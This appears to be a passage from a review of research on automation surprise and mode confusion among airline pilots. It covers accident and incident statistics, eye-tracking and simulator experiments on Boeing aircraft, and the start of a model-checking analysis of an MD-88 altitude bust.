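The PARC/CAST group chose these events because they involved control of the flight path or of the aircraft's energy (its combination of speed and height), so it left out runway incursions, for example. It found the ASRS reports with a keyword search that returned over 1,000, then discarded those outside its scope. Its percentages therefore describe events selected for their relevance to automation, and the group warns that they do not represent all accidents or incidents of the period.

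For each event, a small group of members had to agree on which categories applied. They worked from what the investigators or pilots had written and did not reanalyse the event, so if a report did not discuss the crew's understanding of a mode, they had nothing to record about it.

| What the coders recorded | 26 accidents | 20 major incidents | 734 ASRS reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation behaved in an unexpected or unexplained way | 46% | 60% | 38% |
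| Pilots did not understand the automation well enough to do their job safely | 34% | 30% | 5% |
| Pilots were "out of the loop" and unprepared to take control | 54% | 50% | 12% |
| Pilots were overconfident in the automation | 27% | 15% | 19% |
| Automation was too complex | 12% | 35% | 6% |

One event could fall into several categories. The top row comes closest to automation surprise and covers 12 of the 26 accidents (46%). Even if those 26 had been a random sample of relevant accidents, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 29% to 65%.

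The top row also covers more than mismatches between the automation's state and the pilot's beliefs. PARC/CAST defined it to include behaviour that pilots did not intend or could not explain, so equipment failures count too. In the ASRS reports, unexpected behaviour was one of the categories most closely associated with malfunctions. The 60% for major incidents probably reflects how investigators choose their cases, since a strange failure is often the reason they open an investigation.

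In the PARC/CAST data, the automation "used different control strategies than pilots" in 23% of accidents (six), for instance by managing a descent in a way that no pilot would. Press coverage of the review has reported this figure as the share involving automation surprise, apparently by mistake. Different control strategies can cause surprise, but the review treats the two as separate categories. The same percentage of accident reports mentioned poor training on automation, which adds to the scope for confusion.

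The PARC/CAST figures for mode errors conflict. The main text says investigators cited mode selection errors in 27% of the accidents, or about seven, but an appendix lists only two, with none in the major incidents. The coding form had two nearly identical categories, one for selecting a mode incorrectly and another for a "mode selection error", so the two passages may count different categories. It would be unwise to rely on either number until someone checks the original coding. Comparing the 27% with the 6% from 1996 would not show that mode problems had become more common, because the two reviews used different events and definitions.

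Poor crew coordination and manual-flying errors were each a factor in over 60% of the accidents, more than unexpected automation behavior was. These problems often occurred together, and manual-flying errors also tended to accompany inadequate understanding of the automation and difficulty taking over from it. The percentages do not show how much each problem contributed, because a crew may misunderstand a mode, fail to discuss it and then handle the aircraft badly, all within a minute.

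### What surprised pilots in 2012

For *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) searched ASRS for reports from 2012 in which US airline crews mentioned the autopilot, autothrottle, flight management system or related equipment. Of the 558 reports they found, 234 described an action by the automation that surprised the pilots.

They then broke each event into stages: what triggered it, what else may have contributed, what surprised the crew, how someone detected it, and how the crew recovered. In a typical case, a controller changes an aircraft's route, the pilot makes an error entering the change, and the aircraft later turns the wrong way. Trippe and Mauro recorded the controller's instruction as the first trigger, the faulty entry as the second, and the wrong turn as the surprise.

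In 149 of the 234 cases (64%), the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed a problem. The largest group, 48 cases, involved an unexpected vertical path, while others involved course, altitude or airspeed. In 21 more cases, the pilots noticed unexpected control changes before the aircraft had moved far from where it should have been. These results agree with Woods and Sarter's earlier finding that crews seldom discover a problem from the displays.

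Only ten cases appear under "unexpected mode change", which covers cases in which the crew noticed the mode change itself before it affected the flight. If a mode changed unnoticed and the aircraft later flew through its assigned altitude, the event would count as an altitude surprise. The low count therefore does not mean that mode confusion is a minor part of the total.

Trippe and Mauro could identify what triggered the surprise in 213 cases. The trigger was the pilots' own actions in 140 cases (66%) and the automation or another aircraft system in 24%. The first figure alone overstates pilots' carelessness, because in 73 of the 140 cases they made the error while trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control, and in another fifth they were dealing with an equipment problem. Pilot error without either of these triggers accounts for about 39 cases, or 18% of the 213.

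These divisions are less certain than they appear from the numbers. In some cases the pilots worked out afterwards what they had done, but in others the analysts inferred the cause from a short narrative and their knowledge of how such systems work. Pilots who suspected a faulty component often called maintenance but rarely reported what the mechanics found, so some apparent equipment faults may have been misunderstandings.

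Of the surprises, 55% came during arrival and approach, compared with 13% in cruise. Controllers issue more instructions near an airport, and pilots change modes and routes more often to comply. An error made earlier in the flight may also first take effect there. But part of the difference could come from detection, because controllers watch an aircraft's course and altitude closely at this stage and alert crews to deviations they might otherwise miss. Controllers noticed course deviations before the pilots did in 63% of cases.

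Trippe and Mauro could compare the level of automation before and after recovery in 200 cases. Pilots took manual control in 90 of these and stayed at the same level of automation in 95. Many corrected the entry or selected the right mode. A pilot who understands what went wrong may be better off doing that than disconnecting everything during a busy approach.

### Why reports do not give a rate

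The number of incident reports depends on more than the number of mismatches:

reports = flights × mismatches per flight × share noticed × share reported

Only the number of flights is easy to find, and the other terms can move in opposite directions. An airline that trained its crews to watch for mode changes might receive more reports even as confusion became rarer, because its pilots would notice a larger share of it.

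Reporting also depends on what pilots can see in their own behaviour. Accident investigators described an inadequate understanding of the automation in 34% of the accidents PARC/CAST analysed, whereas the figure for ASRS reports was 5%. Accidents may well involve more serious misunderstandings, which could explain part of the difference. But a pilot who writes that the aircraft "dropped" an altitude restriction may sincerely believe the machine was at fault, while an investigator with the flight data and the manuals can see that the automation followed its rules and the pilot misunderstood them.

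Changes in the air traffic system can also affect the figures. Nearly 60% of the ASRS reports in the 2013 review involved a deviation to the left or right of the intended path, more than the working group had expected. The group plotted these reports by month and found a peak around the end of 2005, when Atlanta and Dallas/Fort Worth were introducing a new type of departure route that aircraft followed using their own navigation computers. Crews had so much trouble staying on these routes that the airports withdrew them, and the number of reports fell. Someone who looked only at the total might have concluded that pilots in general were bad at programming a route.

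De Boer and Hurts's Dutch survey estimated that pilots have about three automation surprises a year. At that rate, 10,000 pilots would have 30,000 surprises a year, or roughly 15,000 events if both pilots in a crew were surprised each time. US airlines employed several times that many pilots in 2012, yet Trippe and Mauro found only 234 cases. Dutch and American pilots may differ, and most surprises are probably too trivial to report, but incident reports evidently contain only a small and unusual part of the total.

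The PARC/CAST working group concluded that the accidents and the incidents it studied did not develop from similar situations. Errors in flying by hand occurred alongside poor crew coordination and inadequate understanding of the automation in the accidents, but alongside bad weather and difficulty in managing tasks in the ASRS incident reports. A safety programme that removed the most commonly reported incidents might therefore leave the rarer, more dangerous ones in place.

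### Counting on ordinary flights

Airlines can get around the reporting problem by putting trained observers in the cockpit, as they do in Line Operations Safety Audits (LOSA). The observers record the threats and errors on a sample of normal flights. PARC/CAST had summary data from 9,155 of these flights and examined over 2,200 of the observers' written accounts more closely.

Observers rated the crew's management of automation as poor or marginal on about 10% of flights during takeoff and climb, and on about 12% during descent, approach and landing. The use of modes contributed to more than 40% of those ratings. Multiplying these figures suggests that observers thought the crew had handled the modes badly on roughly 4% to 5% of flights in each of those phases. Handling a mode badly includes much besides having a false belief about it. But the observers recorded uneventful flights too, so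 the estimate is a rate across all observed flights.

According to the LOSA figures, 63% of errors with the automation had no consequence. Crews caught and acted on 52% before they led to another error or put the aircraft in an undesirable state, so about one error in nine apparently had no consequence even though crews did not catch it.

The observers' accounts also suggest that the usual advice to watch the annunciator is not enough. PARC/CAST found that crews who called out and cross-checked their modes correctly could still be confused about them. Crews who avoided confusion tended to discuss in advance what a mode would do, which the procedures did not require. Several airlines told the working group that they had emphasized reading out modes so much that pilots paid too little attention to where the aircraft was going. Observers can only guess whether a pilot who makes a callout understands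 it.

### What pilots say when asked

Surveys can reach pilots who never file a report. Serious consequences were rare in de Boer and Hurts's survey, which fits the LOSA figures. At the survey's estimate of three surprises a year, a short-haul pilot who makes 300 flights a year would be surprised on roughly one flight in a hundred. The LOSA estimate of four or five in a hundred is higher, but the two do not conflict, because observers also record errors that crews never notice and so cannot report in a questionnaire.

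In 2011, Boeing surveyed airline pilots worldwide about their training on the flight management system. According to PARC/CAST, 61% said that they had repeatedly had difficulty completing tasks with the system during their first six months on their current aircraft, and only 25% said that they had been adequately prepared. Becoming comfortable with the system took 62% of them between three months and a year of airline flying. The topics they suggested training should cover better included automation surprises and transitions between modes.

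This survey does not measure how often pilots are wrong about what the automation is doing, since a pilot may know exactly what the computer is doing and still struggle to make it do something else. The results suggest that mismatches are likely to be most common among pilots new to a type, as both of the Strasbourg pilots were. An average such as three surprises a year could therefore combine a much higher rate among new pilots with a low rate among experienced ones. But experienced pilots may be more surprised when something unusual happens, because they are used to the system behaving in a familiar way.

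Pilots may also define surprise differently. One might count every unexpected mode change, and another only those that required a quick response. Pilots are also more likely to remember a frightening approach than a minor oddity in cruise, so a survey that asks about the most recent surprise could get different results from one that asks about a typical year.

### Complacency or ordinary sense-making

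Researchers who agree on how often automation surprises pilots may still disagree on why. If pilots are surprised because they lost awareness of the automation, perhaps through complacency about a system that almost always works, the remedy is more discipline and monitoring. The sensemaking account instead attributes the surprise to unclear information, which calls for better feedback from the machine.

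Coders had to assume lost awareness or complacency to use some of the categories in the 2013 review. PARC/CAST recorded reduced situation awareness in 58% of the accidents. By their definition, reliance on automation had reduced the pilots' awareness of the aircraft and its surroundings, "resulting in incorrect decisions and/or actions". A coder who chose this category recorded a cause, a state of mind and an effect, although investigators could usually observe only the effect. The overconfidence category similarly describes pilots who "became complacent" and were not vigilant enough.

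Dekker and Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that such labels restate the outcome without explaining it. The reasoning can easily become circular. For example, an investigator may say that a pilot missed a mode change because of complacency, when the evidence of complacency is that the pilot missed the mode change. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008) that researchers can measure these states separately from performance. An experimenter can, for instance, stop a simulated flight before anything has gone wrong and ask the pilot which mode is active.

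That defence of the concepts is good for laboratory work but weaker for accident and incident data, where nobody measured the pilot's awareness beforehand and the coder already knows how the flight ended. De Boer and Dekker compared the two accounts using survey responses from pilots and found that the data fitted the sensemaking account well. This support is useful because the pilots were describing mostly harmless events and had less reason to justify themselves than after a crash. But people describing a past surprise will naturally recall how they made sense of it, and may not know what they had failed to monitor.

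The LOSA data help to guard against hindsight bias. PARC/CAST report that on observed flights, crews went around from only 3% of unstable approaches. They landed safely from the other 97%, though some landings exceeded a limit, for example by touching down slightly long. After the crashes at Amsterdam and San Francisco, it seemed obvious that each crew should have abandoned an unstable approach, and going around is still the safer choice. But crews on the observed flights nearly always continued, so continuing does not by itself show that the accident pilots were unusually careless.

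A comparison with ordinary flights can also strengthen the evidence that an error contributes to accidents. In almost 60% of the accidents, a pilot failed to cross-check the other pilot's entries or actions, more than twice the share on LOSA flights. Investigators and cockpit observers work differently, so the ratio is only approximate, but it is better evidence that checking matters than the accident percentage alone.

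PARC/CAST found that pilots skipped these checks because the data in the computers had become so reliable that careful checking seemed to bring little benefit, and a failure to check rarely affected the flight path. A busy pilot who has verified hundreds of correct entries learns to spend the time on something else. One airline called this a "lack of suspicion" and was trying to train its pilots to be more suspicious. The pilots had drawn a fairly accurate conclusion from experience, although an investigator might call it complacency after an accident. Urging them to be vigilant would not change that experience, so PARC/CAST doubted that stricter procedures or additional checks would solve the problem.

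## Simulator experiments and cockpit observation

Many of the questions that researchers quote pilots as asking about automation come from Earl Wiener's 1989 field study of Boeing 757 crews. Woods and Sarter's extended version of his list includes "What is it doing now?", "How did I get into this mode?" and "Why did it do this?", along with the complaint "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in."

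These questions show that pilots were puzzled, but not why. A pilot who asks "What is it doing now?" may have missed the mode label, or may have read it without knowing what it meant. To tell which, a researcher needs to know what the pilot looked at and already understood, and even in a simulator these are harder to establish than the automation's actual mode.

Wiener also described "clumsy" automation, which adds to the crew's work when they are busiest. If he was right, an observer would see little of the problem on a quiet flight, so experimenters have usually introduced awkward events into the flight and observed what pilots did.

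### Twenty pilots in a 737 trainer

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested 20 volunteer airline pilots on a stationary Boeing 737-300 trainer with all the relevant instruments. Fourteen had flown the type for their airline and averaged about 1,000 hours in aircraft with computer displays. The other six were finishing their training on it and had no hours in aircraft with such displays.

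Each pilot flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. An instructor sat in the other seat and played the air traffic controller. An observer sat behind them with a sheet listing the ways each event could unfold, and recorded what the pilot did. Some tests were tasks, such as rejoining the planned route after a detour. Others were questions, which the experimenters mostly asked during quiet parts of the flight without stopping the simulation. They wanted to find out whether pilots could use their knowledge in a cockpit, not just recite it in a classroom.

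The pilots handled routine tasks well. Fewer than six had any difficulty with changing a route, setting up a holding pattern or entering an altitude restriction. Most of their difficulties came from events that airline pilots rarely encounter.

In one scenario, the experimenters asked each pilot just before takeoff how they would abandon it at 40 knots. On this aircraft the autothrottle pushes the throttles to takeoff thrust and controls them until 64 knots, when the annunciator shows "THR HOLD" and the pilot can move them freely. Sixteen of the 20 pilots said they would close the throttles, select reverse thrust and brake. None of them mentioned disconnecting the autothrottle, which would otherwise drive the throttles forward again. Three realised the omission when the experimenters asked about it directly, and two were unsure and said they would hold the throttles back by hand.

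Only four of the 20 pilots gave the right answer immediately, and one of those four thought disconnecting was merely standard procedure. Even if the volunteers were typical of 737 pilots, this result is compatible with a true share of about 8% to 42%.

The gap was in these pilots' mental models or in their use of them, since the aircraft had not moved yet and no display could have misled them. Sarter and Woods could partly separate the two causes. Thirteen pilots did not understand how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff, and another three understood but failed to apply that knowledge to the question. Sarter and Woods call the second problem inert knowledge, meaning facts that a person can state but does not use when they matter.

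The pilots described how they would abort the takeoff but did not perform it, so their answers may not show what they would have done. Some argued afterwards that in a real aborted takeoff they would have held the throttles closed. Sarter and Woods doubted this, since a pilot who does not expect the throttles to move has no reason to keep a hand on them. The experimenters could have settled the question by having the pilots abort the takeoff in the trainer.

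The second rare event came on the final approach, after the autopilot had locked on to the radio beams that lead to the runway. The experimenters asked how the pilot would get out of approach mode if a controller ordered a new heading and altitude to avoid another aircraft. The pilot could press the go-around buttons on the throttles, switch off the autopilot and both flight directors, or retune the radio. Three pilots knew all three methods, seven knew none, and seven others named at least one method that worked and at least one that did not. Six pilots thought that pressing the approach button again would cancel the mode, as it would on many household devices. Eight months after the report appeared, the crew at Nagoya knew that their aircraft was in go-around mode but could not get it out of that mode.

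Sarter and Woods also asked pilots to predict which labels the annunciator would show. Five of the 20 expected both important labels during the takeoff run, and only one could give the full sequence. This is a strict test, because people often recognise labels they could not recall. But the labels are meant to help pilots check that the takeoff is proceeding normally, and a pilot who does not expect "THR HOLD" is unlikely to notice if it is missing.

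### When the sign of trouble is something missing

The 737 experiment included one failure that pilots had to find for themselves. When the aircraft was at about 3,000 feet on the approach, the experimenters cut off the glideslope signal, the beam that marks the correct descent angle. The glideslope indicator and the flight director bars disappeared from the main attitude display, and the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. The only warning flag was on a small standby instrument.

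Some pilots looking directly at the display took several minutes to notice that a symbol had disappeared. Nobody timed them, so no average is available. The experiment suggests that removing a symbol is a poor way to alert pilots to a fault. The A330 also removed its flight director bars when Air France 447 lost its airspeed readings, but in that case an alarm sounded too.

Once the pilots had found the failure, the experimenters asked what it would do to the aircraft. About 54% answered correctly, and 15% knew how the effect would differ below 1,500 feet. These percentages fit a group of 13 but not one of 20, so some pilots were probably not asked. Still, the pilots who answered wrongly already knew what had failed, so their errors were a separate problem from the missed information that had delayed discovery of the failure.

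### What experience teaches

The 14 experienced pilots did clearly better than the six trainees on only three of the test tasks. One of these tasks was to predict what would happen if they selected too steep a climb in vertical-speed mode. The automation changes mode to protect the airspeed, but all six trainees and five of the experienced pilots failed to predict this.

Experience helped more to prevent a simple slip, which was entering a new target and then forgetting to engage the mode that would use it. Five of the six trainees did this, nine times in all, and two of the experienced pilots did it once each. Sarter and Woods suggest that the layout contributed, because pilots enter route data on a keyboard and then have to press a button on a different panel. Experience did less to prevent pilots from engaging approach mode without first lowering the altitude on the panel. Three trainees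 and five experienced pilots made this error and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

Airline pilots can work for years with a few familiar methods and rarely use other parts of their mental model of the automation. A poor display gives little sign of errors in those parts. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant said after the flight. Sarter and Woods thought that pilots with line experience did worse than earlier surveys would have predicted, which suggests overconfidence. The comparison is weak, though, because the surveys asked general questions of different pilots.

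Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, tested the effect of experience in a much larger group. They gave 202 airline pilots short written accounts of events in which automation had surprised a crew without malfunctioning, and asked for as many explanations as the pilots could think of. They could use 178 of the questionnaires. Every pilot received the takeoff event in the table below, and each of the other four events went to half of the pilots. The last column shows how many pilots gave only acceptable explanations.

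| What the crew saw | What the automation was doing | Pilots who explained it |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft flew through the beam aligned with the runway | It met the beam at too sharp an angle, too fast or too close in to turn in time | 74 of 89 (83%) |
| The pilot set a lower altitude during altitude capture, and the aircraft kept climbing | It was already in capture mode and did not respond to the new input | 44 of 89 (49%) |
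| The pilot selected a heading just after takeoff, and the aircraft flew straight on | It would not turn until it reached a preset height | 86 of 178 (48%) |
| The pilot entered a new runway, and the aircraft did not join the approach | The change left a gap in the stored route, so it held its last heading | 26 of 89 (29%) |
| The aircraft missed its altitude restrictions in a correctly programmed descent | It could not meet them from its position, height and speed, by a calculation that the crew could not see | 19 of 89 (21%) |

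The study's abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, but 19 and 86 are the lowest and highest numbers of pilots in the last column. The percentages run from 21% to 83%.

Neither rank, years of flying nor total hours predicted how well a pilot did. More time in automated aircraft went with slightly worse answers, but the relation was too weak to rule out chance. The pilots' experience ranged from a few months to 42 years, so a lack of variety does not explain these results. Their opinions of the automation did predict their scores, together accounting for about 29% of the variation. Pilots who considered the flight management system more predictable gave better explanations.

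In the descent event, the pilots who did best rated the system as both more predictable and more complex, which is consistent with a machine that follows many rules. Pilots probably find the system predictable because they understand it, so the ratings don't show that teaching pilots to regard it as predictable would improve their understanding.

Mauro and colleagues argue that understanding fell as the automation became more complex. The first event has an equivalent in manual flying, since a pilot who reaches the beam too fast will also overshoot it. Understanding the middle two requires knowledge of autopilot rules that have no manual equivalent, and the last two depend on data inside the flight management computer. This explanation is plausible, but five events are few, they differ in other ways, and the published ordering by complexity closely follows the ordering by score.

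The questionnaire also said that an event might not apply to the aircraft a pilot currently flew, so some pilots may have failed to explain behaviour they would never meet. But they had every relevant fact in front of them and nothing else to do, so they could not miss a label or run out of time. Their wrong answers are therefore good evidence of gaps in their mental models, at least for the runway and descent events, where about six in ten gave no acceptable explanation.

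### A wrong mode on the approach

Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, recreated something close to the suspected error at Strasbourg. Airline pilots flew approaches by selecting a flight path angle and monitored them with both a head-up display and ordinary instruments. On one approach, an experimenter secretly triggered vertical-speed mode instead, and the aircraft began to descend much too fast.

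Ten of the 12 pilots failed to detect the high descent rate before the aircraft had departed significantly from its path. The sample is tiny, but probably more than half of all pilots would miss it under the same conditions. A website that Rosenkrans cites describes a 1995 experiment in which 11 of 12 pilots deviated significantly after an uncommanded vertical mode change that was annunciated normally. This may well be the same experiment, counted differently.

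The result makes the mode-confusion account of Strasbourg more believable, because it shows that competent pilots can overlook the consequences of this mix-up even while monitoring the approach. It cannot show that the Strasbourg captain made the mistake, since here the experimenter made it for the pilots. It also does not distinguish the two kinds of failure. The pilots surely knew the difference between an angle and a rate of descent, so they probably missed the information, but only eye tracking could show whether they had looked at the label.

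### Eye movements on the 747-400

In the talk *What's it doing now?*, Mumaw (2000) describes a simulator experiment by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, a team from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, who all flew only the Boeing 747-400, took turns on a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. They used their airlines' own checklists and procedures. A camera system tracked where they looked, and after the flight they took a test on how the automation works.

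The team built events into the whole flight. A late change of runway deleted the takeoff speeds and left a gap in the route. Controllers directed the aircraft off its stored path, and the pilot then had to get the automation to rejoin it. At three points the experimenters changed a label on the annunciator to one that made no sense in the circumstances, to see whether anyone would notice.

The most informative event concerned vertical navigation (VNAV), the group of modes in which the autopilot follows the stored profile of climbs and descents. The experimenters had the aircraft cruise in VNAV ALT, which holds the current altitude and does not begin the descent at the planned point. The pilot needed to get the aircraft into VNAV PTH, which follows the stored path.

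*Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, by Mumaw and Billman, reports that four of 20 pilots acted in time to keep the aircraft from flying past the descent point. Nine of the other 16 had looked at the VNAV ALT label but did nothing. When the aircraft flew past the descent point, many of the pilots were surprised and could not explain why.

Nine of the 16 pilots who failed had seen the correct label. If the four successful pilots had also looked at it, nine of the 13 who saw it did not act on it. A brighter or larger label would probably have made little difference to these nine. It might have helped the other seven, who apparently never looked at the label, but some of them might also have seen it and not acted on it.

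Mumaw and Billman offer two explanations for the nine pilots' behavior. The pilots may have registered only "VNAV" and not which version was active, or they may have read the whole label without knowing what that version does. The test after the flight covered each version to help distinguish these explanations. A pilot who explains VNAV ALT correctly on the test but ignored it during the flight either missed the information or failed to apply it, whereas one who cannot explain it has a faulty mental model. The published summary of the experiment attributes the problem to both displays that show too little and gaps in understanding, but does not give the number of pilots in each group.

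The nonsensical labels are harder to interpret. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) reports that a number of pilots looked straight at them without showing surprise or confusion or intervening. If the experimenters changed only the label, the aircraft went on flying as before, and a pilot who ignored the label still had the right idea of what the autopilot was doing, so the lack of reaction does not necessarily indicate a failure of mode awareness. Ignoring the label would have been dangerous only if it had been true. These events show that pilots do not examine the annunciator closely, while the VNAV event shows that this can leave them with a false expectation.

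### Why looking is not enough

Eye trackers record where a person is looking, but the person's attention may be elsewhere. Mumaw and Billman cite research by Casner and Schooler, who found that pilots' minds sometimes wander to a holiday or a family matter while their eyes stay on the instruments. A pilot may also stare at a display while working out a complicated radio instruction. Conversely, people notice movement at the edge of their vision without turning to look.

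Expectation also affects what pilots notice. In a well-known experiment by Simons and Chabris, people following part of the action in a video often failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. Pilots are in a similar situation when they check a setting that has been correct on every previous flight. Mumaw and Billman suggest that this is how a crew can look at the flaps before takeoff and not see that they are set wrongly, as happened before the Spanair crash at Madrid in 2008.

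Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, describe monitoring as making sense of a situation, which involves more than moving the eyes. Pilots compare what the instruments show with what they expect from their mental model. On this view, a wrong model can lead a pilot to miss information. A pilot who does not know that VNAV has several versions has no reason to read past the word "VNAV", and one who does not expect the autothrottle to change mode has no reason to look at its label when it does.

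This weakens the distinction between the two but does not remove it. The pilots who noticed the glideslope failure late and then explained its effects correctly had an adequate model of the failure but had trouble detecting it.

### How often pilots look at the mode display

Sarter's 2024 report for the FAA reviews 20 eye-tracking studies of pilots. One of its conclusions is that pilots tend to judge what the automation is doing more from the raw data (the aircraft's actual speed, height and course) than from the annunciator. This agrees with the incident reports. The habit is reasonable because the raw data show whether the aircraft is safe in any mode, but a wrong mode may produce normal readings for some time, as happened with the autothrottles at Amsterdam and San Francisco.

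The monitoring pilot looks at the annunciator more often than the flying pilot does in every phase of flight. Pilots also look at their instruments differently when the autopilot is flying. In a 1978 experiment by Spady, which Sarter summarises, seven airline pilots spent 73% of their time looking at the flight director when they flew an approach by hand. When the autopilot flew it, they spent 52%, and individual glances were half as long. The cockpit was an older kind without computer displays, so the percentages would not carry over to a modern aircraft, but the direction of the change makes sense because a pilot flying by hand needs the flight director from second to second.

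In an experiment with six Airbus A320 crews, researchers made the two pilots' airspeed displays drift slowly apart without telling them. Crews who spent more time checking the other pilot's display found the discrepancy sooner. With so few crews, the relation could partly reflect differences in overall pilot skill. But pilots have to decide to compare the displays, and looking longer at one display cannot replace that comparison.

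### The 30 to 40 percent figure

Articles on mode awareness often repeat the claim that pilots fail to notice 30 to 40 percent of the mode changes on the annunciator. Rosenkrans takes the figure from a 2004 conference paper by Daniel Boorman and Randall Mumaw of Boeing. They note that the display briefly draws a green box round a new label, then write that "Boeing research indicates that 30–40 percent of these changes go undetected." They do not name the research in that passage.

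The 747-400 experiment is an obvious candidate. Mumaw worked on both, Boeing took part, and his 2000 talk lists missed mode changes among the questions the experiment was meant to answer. The same passage in the 2004 paper also reports that some pilots wrongly think all VNAV modes take their altitudes from the stored flight plan. That would fit too, since a pilot who believed it would expect a descent from VNAV ALT. But this evidence is circumstantial, and Boeing had other research under way on how pilots use automation.

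Without the original study, it is unclear how many pilots took part, what kinds of mode change were involved, and what "undetected" means. If it means that the pilot did not look at the label within some number of seconds, the figure leaves out changes that pilots looked at but did not take in, and wrongly includes changes that pilots already knew were coming. If it means that the pilot did not mention the change, the figure probably includes many changes that pilots noticed without saying so.

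A rough calculation shows why the figure should not alarm anyone by itself. The ordinary climb to 14,000 feet involved three automatic mode changes. If pilots independently missed each with a probability of 30% to 40%, the chance of missing at least one would be:

1 − 0.7³ = 66% to 1 − 0.6³ = 78%

The real number would be lower, because two of the changes happen together and a pilot who sees one will tend to see the other. Even so, pilots would miss a mode change on a large share of normal climbs. But cockpit observers judged that crews had handled the modes badly on about one flight in twenty. Most missed changes must therefore be harmless, because they are changes the pilot expected anyway.

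The exceptions can be serious. Rosenkrans quotes a 737-700 captain's report from December 2007. The aircraft was turning to an assigned heading when it flew into another aircraft's wake, which switched the flight director from following the heading to control wheel steering mode. Neither pilot noticed, and the aircraft went about 70 degrees off course, with other traffic nearby, before a controller intervened. A rate that gives this event the same weight as an expected level-off is of little use for measuring danger, and a more useful study would count unexpected changes separately.

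### From the simulator to an airline flight

The experiments overstate how often pilots meet these problems. An airline pilot may go a whole career without an autothrottle problem during an aborted takeoff, but the volunteers in the 737 trainer faced one within an hour, along with an abandoned approach and a failed glideslope. Sarter and Woods chose these events because earlier work had pointed to weaknesses in those areas. Their results show how pilots cope with such situations, but data on how often the situations arise has to come from airline operations.

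Knowing that someone is watching probably has the opposite effect. A pilot with an observer behind the seat, or wearing an eye tracker, is likely to be more careful than on the fourth flight of a working day. The 737 volunteers also had instructions not to hurry. Being watched is unlikely to have made them forget the autothrottle, so the evidence of gaps in knowledge is fairly safe from this objection. The eye-tracking results are more vulnerable, since pilots who know their gaze is being recorded may look at instruments because they think they ought to.

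In both the 737 and the 747 experiments, a member of the research team sat in the second pilot's seat. This kept conditions the same for every participant, but it removed a colleague who might have said "we're in VNAV ALT". Sarter notes that most eye-tracking studies still record one pilot, although airliners carry two with different duties. An ordinary crew would presumably catch more than either pilot alone, but only to a limited extent, because two pilots with the same training are likely to share the same gaps in knowledge.

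Pilots can also miss a colleague's warning. In a 2013 BEA study of go-arounds, which Sarter also describes, one pilot was so busy setting the altitude and heading on the control panel that he did not see the aircraft climbing well past its target of 2,500 feet. Nor did he take in the other pilot's call that they were passing 3,000. He lost track of the aircraft because he was giving instructions to the automation, which is what Wiener meant by clumsiness.

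The 1993 report still has some relevance, even though few airlines still fly the 737-300 and the particular speeds and buttons it describes are of little use to a pilot now. In the 737 trainer, 15 of the 20 pilots failed to predict the full pair of labels that ends with "THR HOLD". In 2013, the Asiana crew at San Francisco lost automatic speed control when their autothrottle entered a mode with a similar label, HOLD. The two modes work in different phases of flight, and knowing one would not have taught the Asiana pilot the other. But in both cases the pilot needed to know when the autothrottle stops moving the throttles, and the cockpit display marked that moment by changing a few letters.

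## Formal comparison of the machine with the pilot's model

Analysts can look for some mismatches between the automation and a pilot's model of it before anyone flies. They write out the automation's rules and a simpler version that a pilot might believe, then have a computer search for events that would make the two disagree. By contrast, Sarter and Woods needed 20 pilots and a trainer to find out how many would forget to disconnect the autothrottle in an aborted takeoff.

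Both descriptions are **state machines**. A state machine consists of the states a system can be in, a list of events, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and event. A light switch, for example, has two states and one event. In **model checking**, a program searches such a machine exhaustively. It starts from the initial state, tries every possible event, and repeats this from each new state. It stops when it reaches a state that breaks a stated condition or when it runs out of new states. If it finds a violation, it prints the events that led there.

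### The climb to 5,000 feet

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, demonstrates the method on an altitude deviation described by Everett Palmer of NASA. It was one of five that Palmer reported, and it occurred in a study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators.

The MD-88 autopilot's pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs. In vertical speed mode, the aircraft climbs at a selected rate, and in indicated airspeed (IAS) mode, at whatever rate keeps its speed constant. The climb continues indefinitely unless a separate setting, altitude capture, is armed to stop it at the selected altitude. Near that altitude, the autopilot enters another pitch mode, ALT CAP, which gradually levels the aircraft off. On entering this mode, the autopilot also disarms altitude capture.

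The crew had abandoned an approach and levelled off at 2,100 feet when a controller cleared them to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 on the panel, which armed altitude capture, and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he pressed the IAS button. Three seconds later the autopilot entered ALT CAP, and the "ALT" label disappeared from the part of the annunciator that shows armed modes. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute.

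Turning the wheel switched the autopilot from ALT CAP back to vertical speed mode, with nothing armed to stop the climb. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet with the altitude warning sounding.

The captain was wrong about the cause, because altitude capture had armed and then disarmed. If he had turned the wheel a second earlier, the aircraft would have climbed faster and still stopped at 5,000 feet.

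### Finding the trap by search

Rushby describes the autopilot with two variables:

- pitch_mode, which is vert_speed, ias, alt_cap or alt_hold
- capture_armed, which is true or false

He leaves out the actual speeds and altitudes. Two events, "near" and "arrived", represent the aircraft approaching and reaching the selected altitude. The remaining events are the pilot's actions, and turning the vertical speed wheel counts as selecting vertical speed mode.

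The pilot's model has a single variable, ideal_capture, which is true when the pilot expects the climb to stop at the selected altitude. This pilot believes that once capture is armed, it stays armed until the aircraft arrives or the pilot cancels it. Leaving out ALT CAP does not make the model bad, because a pilot may know about ALT CAP and reasonably regard it as a detail of how the aircraft levels off, just as "climb to 14,000 and stop" leaves out several mode changes.

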